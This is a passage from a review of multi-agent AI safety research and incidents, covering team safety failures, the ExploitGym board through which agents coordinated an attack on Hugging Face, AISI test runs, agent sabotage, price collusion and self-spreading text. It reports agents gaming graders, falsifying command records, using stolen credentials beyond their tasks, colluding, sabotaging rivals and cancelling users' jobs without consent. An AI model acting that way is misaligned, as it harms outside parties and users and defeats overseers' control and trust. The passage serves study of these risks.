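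A team can also fail because nobody checks the combined result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in teams with no bad member. One manager and eight coders, arranged as a star, wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

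A single agent facing this choice usually caught more cases than a team. Among the five Anthropic models tested, the gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable; about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7; and 5 points or less for the other two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's results on one task were a poor predictor of its results on the other.

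Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each coder keeps to its own part and nobody is responsible for the safety of the whole.

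More communication did not reliably help. Across the models, a group chat raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an estimated 12.5 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to edit any file, raised the share by 26.4 points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 31.8 points. Neither peer review nor telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety helped reliably.

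A safety lead would probably help against a cheating coder too, since the lead would test the combined work. But the lead can change everyone's code, so a bad lead could do as much damage as a bad hub. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only cooperative teams, so their results don't show whether a second agent should check the lead.

### One agent per user or one agent for all

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that had no common goal. Each agent served a different user, but they all shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar or a group booking. The paper compared these teams to a single coordinator that served every user.

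The coordinator usually did better than the teams. With the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible value as a coordinator, 30 percent as a team whose agents could message one another, and 7 percent as a team whose agents could not. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this defection-like interference usually produced more value overall than other runs of the same scenario. Some of the agents may have been freeing up budget for more important work, at the expense of users who had not agreed. Inaction was also a serious problem. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

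Adding a lead agent helped. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, Claude teams serving four or eight users outperformed the coordinator, though teams serving sixteen did not. The lead's central position may not have been essential, because Opus 5 agents in the merge queue did about as well without a lead once they all knew the order of priority.

Direct messages did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, teams without direct messages did as well as or better than teams with them for all but one model. In the group bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Paliskara and colleagues found that the ordering agent had been sent this request in at least 94 percent of cases, but had it in view when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 percent.

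They then reran bookings that had failed. With Opus 5, 46 percent succeeded on a plain rerun and 47 percent when only a lead could place the order. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent succeeded. The block did not change the links in the message graph. Agents were already receiving the messages but acting before they read them.

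## Incidents and open-ended trials with many agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents could see one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Several hundred of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### A message board that nobody planned

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, each in its own isolated environment. But they all got their software packages from one internal service, and any agent that could install packages could also leave text there for the others to read.

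Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and those agents made some errors.

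Between 8 and 13 July, agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board. Fifty-three agents posted 1,188 messages in the board's first three hours. About 95 percent of the agents ran on one unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had planned a message graph with no links. A board that 1,200 agents can read and write to creates 719,400 links, one between every pair of agents. The result is close to a complete network, which has the lowest epidemic threshold of any layout.

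Most of the messages shared ways to cheat on the benchmark. Agents also posted stolen credentials, working code, requests for help and work assignments. Many agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the secret strings without using the flaw, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the strings. Much of the later activity, including the attack, was an attempt to learn about the supposed check or deceive it. In the experiments on false beliefs, honest neighbours could correct an error because they had evidence against it. Extra links did not help here because the agents had drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same published paper, and none could see the real grader.

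Although every agent could read the board, a few agents directed much of the work. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Activity fell sharply after 12 July, when the 11 most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped running. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, so the drop doesn't show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

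The agents defected against OpenAI and Hugging Face but cooperated closely with one another. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. A structure that helps agents cooperate can therefore also help them collude against people outside the group.

### How agents explained joining the attack

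Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One that did reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This agent's reasoning looks like spread by exposure, but most agents gave other reasons. The table covers 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons. An AI model classified the reasons, and Wijk and colleagues had little time to check its classifications.

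| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The table has no category for agents that joined because others already had, so it can't show how common this was. Agents may also have been influenced by their peers without mentioning it.

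The timing suggests that seeing a method succeed influenced the agents more than just seeing others cheat. Agents had watched one another cheat since 8 July. On the morning of 11 July, one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the method and posted it. Among 533 agents on the board at the time, the share taking part then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent, though some took part only briefly.

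Ease of copying also seems to have mattered. At least three agents appear to have found ways to falsify the record of their own commands before any such method became popular, but the method that spread came with ready-to-use code and instructions. Falsified records eventually appeared in at least 96 transcripts, all in small tests.

Agents could also spread restraint through the board. One agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But no agent tried to alert a person to the attack, and at most six considered reporting any of the misbehaviour they saw.

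### Were these agents already inclined to cheat?

Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Their peers' example may then have mostly given them a justification for what they were doing anyway.

OpenAI's figures support this objection. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. In a training run on 13 May, an agent that could not find a file used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for it, apparently without prompting from other agents.

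This kind of selection can make a harmless board look very influential. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 agents would attack an outside company whenever they had the means, and only those 1,000 search widely enough to find the board. All the agents on the board, and no others, would then join an attack, even if reading the board had no effect on them.

However, the objection doesn't fully explain the events of 11 July. An agent willing to cheat on a test may not be willing to attack a company, and the rise from 20 to over 90 percent occurred among agents that had already found the board. The new method, the example of others and the assignments arrived together during those hours, and any or all of them could have caused the rise.

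Agents clearly got credentials and code from the board that they had not found themselves. It is less clear how much a shared board helps in general. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared two groups searching for software flaws: 45 agents that shared a forum, and agents that worked independently. The forum group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the forum group used about four times as many tokens and searched more code. In the code that both groups searched, they found flaws at similar rates per token. Sharing probably helps more in an attack with many steps that depend on earlier ones than in a search that agents can easily divide up.

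To measure the board's effect, OpenAI would have needed to randomly assign agents to a shared or private package service and give both groups the same tasks. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied came almost entirely from agents that had used the board. The agents that never found it would make a poor comparison group, because they mostly had easier tasks or less time. The incident shows that agents can build a channel and organise through it. But without a suitable comparison group, it can't show how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own, or whether a sparser network would have contained the attack.

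### Links through a shared environment

The agents had an earlier board before the one in July. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the same package service asking others for a file, and by the next day more agents were finding and writing notes. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July after agents had overloaded and compromised it, then switched to a fresh copy with the old messages erased. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board running by the next day.

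Training had probably taught the agents to look for other channels. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels, whose use was then reinforced by training. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data that agents should not have shared, rose sharply. Removing a link may therefore protect a system only briefly if the agents have learned to replace it.

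Shared storage can also link agents that never run at the same time. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. As with cheating code in a shared repository, stopping the earlier agents did not end the influence of what they had written.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 test runs on two cybersecurity challenges between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to passages of its technical paper that the blogger Simon Willison quotes.

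Although these runs were separate tests, some also made contact with one another through a public website they could all access. Anderson reports that Mythos 5 agents coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent published its account credentials so that other runs could use them, and later left written instructions for coordinating.

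A diagram of who may message whom would not have shown the links in either incident. A designer also needs to list every place where one agent can leave something that another can read, including package stores, logs and public websites. The list should cover anything that outlasts a run, because a later agent may find it. Not every shared service will become a message board. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs, and most of OpenAI's agents never used the board.

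### When identical agents defect together

Agents that are kept apart can't copy one another, but they can still make the same decision for the same reason. In one of Anthropic's trials, agents that could communicate played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to their similarity, since agents can differ only in their model, surrounding software and context. Because these agents could communicate, the trial alone doesn't show that they would have defected together without contact.

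Other trials provide better evidence that similar agents can make the same choice without communicating. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name. In a writing workshop, agents in several separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although the instructions did not suggest a subject.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents both invented ideas independently and copied them from each other. Wijk and colleagues found that two agents created personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and the second agent apparently had not seen the first one's mailbox. Later, another agent looked at an existing mailbox and copied the idea. A count of mailboxes over time would show steady growth but not which agents had copied.

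Similarity among agents changes the risk even if the average rate of defection stays the same. Suppose each of eight agents has a 10 percent chance of defecting in a given round. If they decide independently, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one defects, but only a 1 in 100 million chance that all eight do. If they always decide alike, there is a 10 percent chance that all eight defect, and otherwise none does. The average is 0.8 defectors per round in both cases. But a system that fails only when four or more agents defect would fail in about 0.5 percent of rounds if the agents decide independently and 10 percent if they decide alike.

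Cutting the links between agents cannot reduce defection below the rate at which they defect on their own, which was 33 percent in Vaid's live coding teams.

A second copy of the same model is also a weak safeguard. If a coder cheats on 10 percent of tasks and an independent reviewer misses 10 percent of cheats, 1 percent of tasks end in an undetected cheat. If the reviewer excuses every case in which the coder cheats, the figure stays at 10 percent. For this reason, Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family. Anthropic expects agents in real use to act less alike than those in its trials, because they will have different histories and often run on different models.

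Similarity among agents could protect cooperation. If all agents are bound to make the same choice, they can only all cooperate or all defect, and they all prefer the first outcome. An agent that understood this would have a reason to cooperate even in a single round. The agents in Anthropic's trial evidently did not reason this way, or did not trust the others to.

Identical agents can also exhaust a shared resource without hostile intent. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests, checking up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Each agent gained a little by asking more often, but together they blocked almost everyone. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but agents can also use such a forum for other purposes, as they did on the Hugging Face board.

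### Fixing prices through a public listing

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a market where each bought a product at the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

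A public listing can support high prices because it lets sellers respond quickly to a price cut. Suppose two sellers with unit costs of 10 charge 14 and share 100 buyers equally, so each earns 50 × 4 = 200 per round. If one cuts its price to 13, it wins all the buyers and earns 300 that round. If the other matches the cut in the next round, each earns 150 from then on. The seller that cut its price gains 100 once but loses 50 in every later round, so it is worse off overall after more than two later rounds. Buyers pay more when the sellers don't compete.

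Matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Sellers that competed fully would also match, at a price near the wholesale cost of 10, and copies of one model might choose the same price without looking at the listing. Anthropic calls the result collusion but does not say where the prices settled. If they stayed well above 10, removing the private channel helped buyers little. A marketplace can't easily remove the listing too, because buyers need to see the prices.

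### Sabotage between agents with conflicting tasks

Agents running on the same model can also work against each other if their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

Agents running on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those an agent had first locked the others out and then reversed the lockout.

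The situation resembles a hawk-dove game more than a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent wants the others to give way, but if nobody does, they keep destroying one another's work and the program may become unusable. Agents that reached a truce often did so through notes in the shared files, using the same environment that made sabotage possible. Anthropic did not vary the links between the agents, so the trial doesn't show whether a different message graph would have reduced the fighting. Giving each agent its own copy of the program would have removed the conflict from the interaction graph.

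A truce did not always serve the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to find the best-performing language, and the losers abandoned their original instructions. One agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language. An observer who counted only sabotage would have recorded these episodes as successes.

### Self-spreading text on Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues examined activity on Moltbook, which had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. They identified several attempts to plant self-spreading ideas but found no evidence that any had spread very successfully, even though a site with so many agents might seem ideal for spreading harmful ideas.

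They also built a local copy of the site and tried to develop messages that would spread there. The method had worked in chains of private conversations, but it failed on the copy. Agents were more suspicious of posts on a social network than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the effect. Even when a post converted one agent, that agent's own posts were too weak to convert others. Only a hybrid method had moderate success, combining persuasion with ordinary malware that overwrote agents' instructions.

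Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an idea tends to spread exponentially if each converted agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of converting each one. In the private conversations, p depended on where an agent had saved the idea. Agents that had saved it in the instruction file they load at the start of every session converted 55 percent of their partners, so two contacts each would be enough for exponential spread. Agents that had saved it elsewhere converted 17 percent and would need about six.

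A low conversion rate is a more likely reason for the failure than Moltbook's structure, given how the same kind of message fared on the local copy. The structure probably doesn't explain it, because large hubs like those Hou and Ji found there usually help an outbreak persist. The evidence is not conclusive, since most agents replied to very few others and the number that read each post is unknown. The idea may also have spread unnoticed, because agents tend to reword ideas as they pass them on.

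The contrast with the Hugging Face board suggests that defection needs more than an open channel to spread. Agents on that board had similar tasks, mostly ran on the same model and could immediately use what they read. Moltbook's agents worked for different owners, and the planted messages usually offered them nothing they needed.
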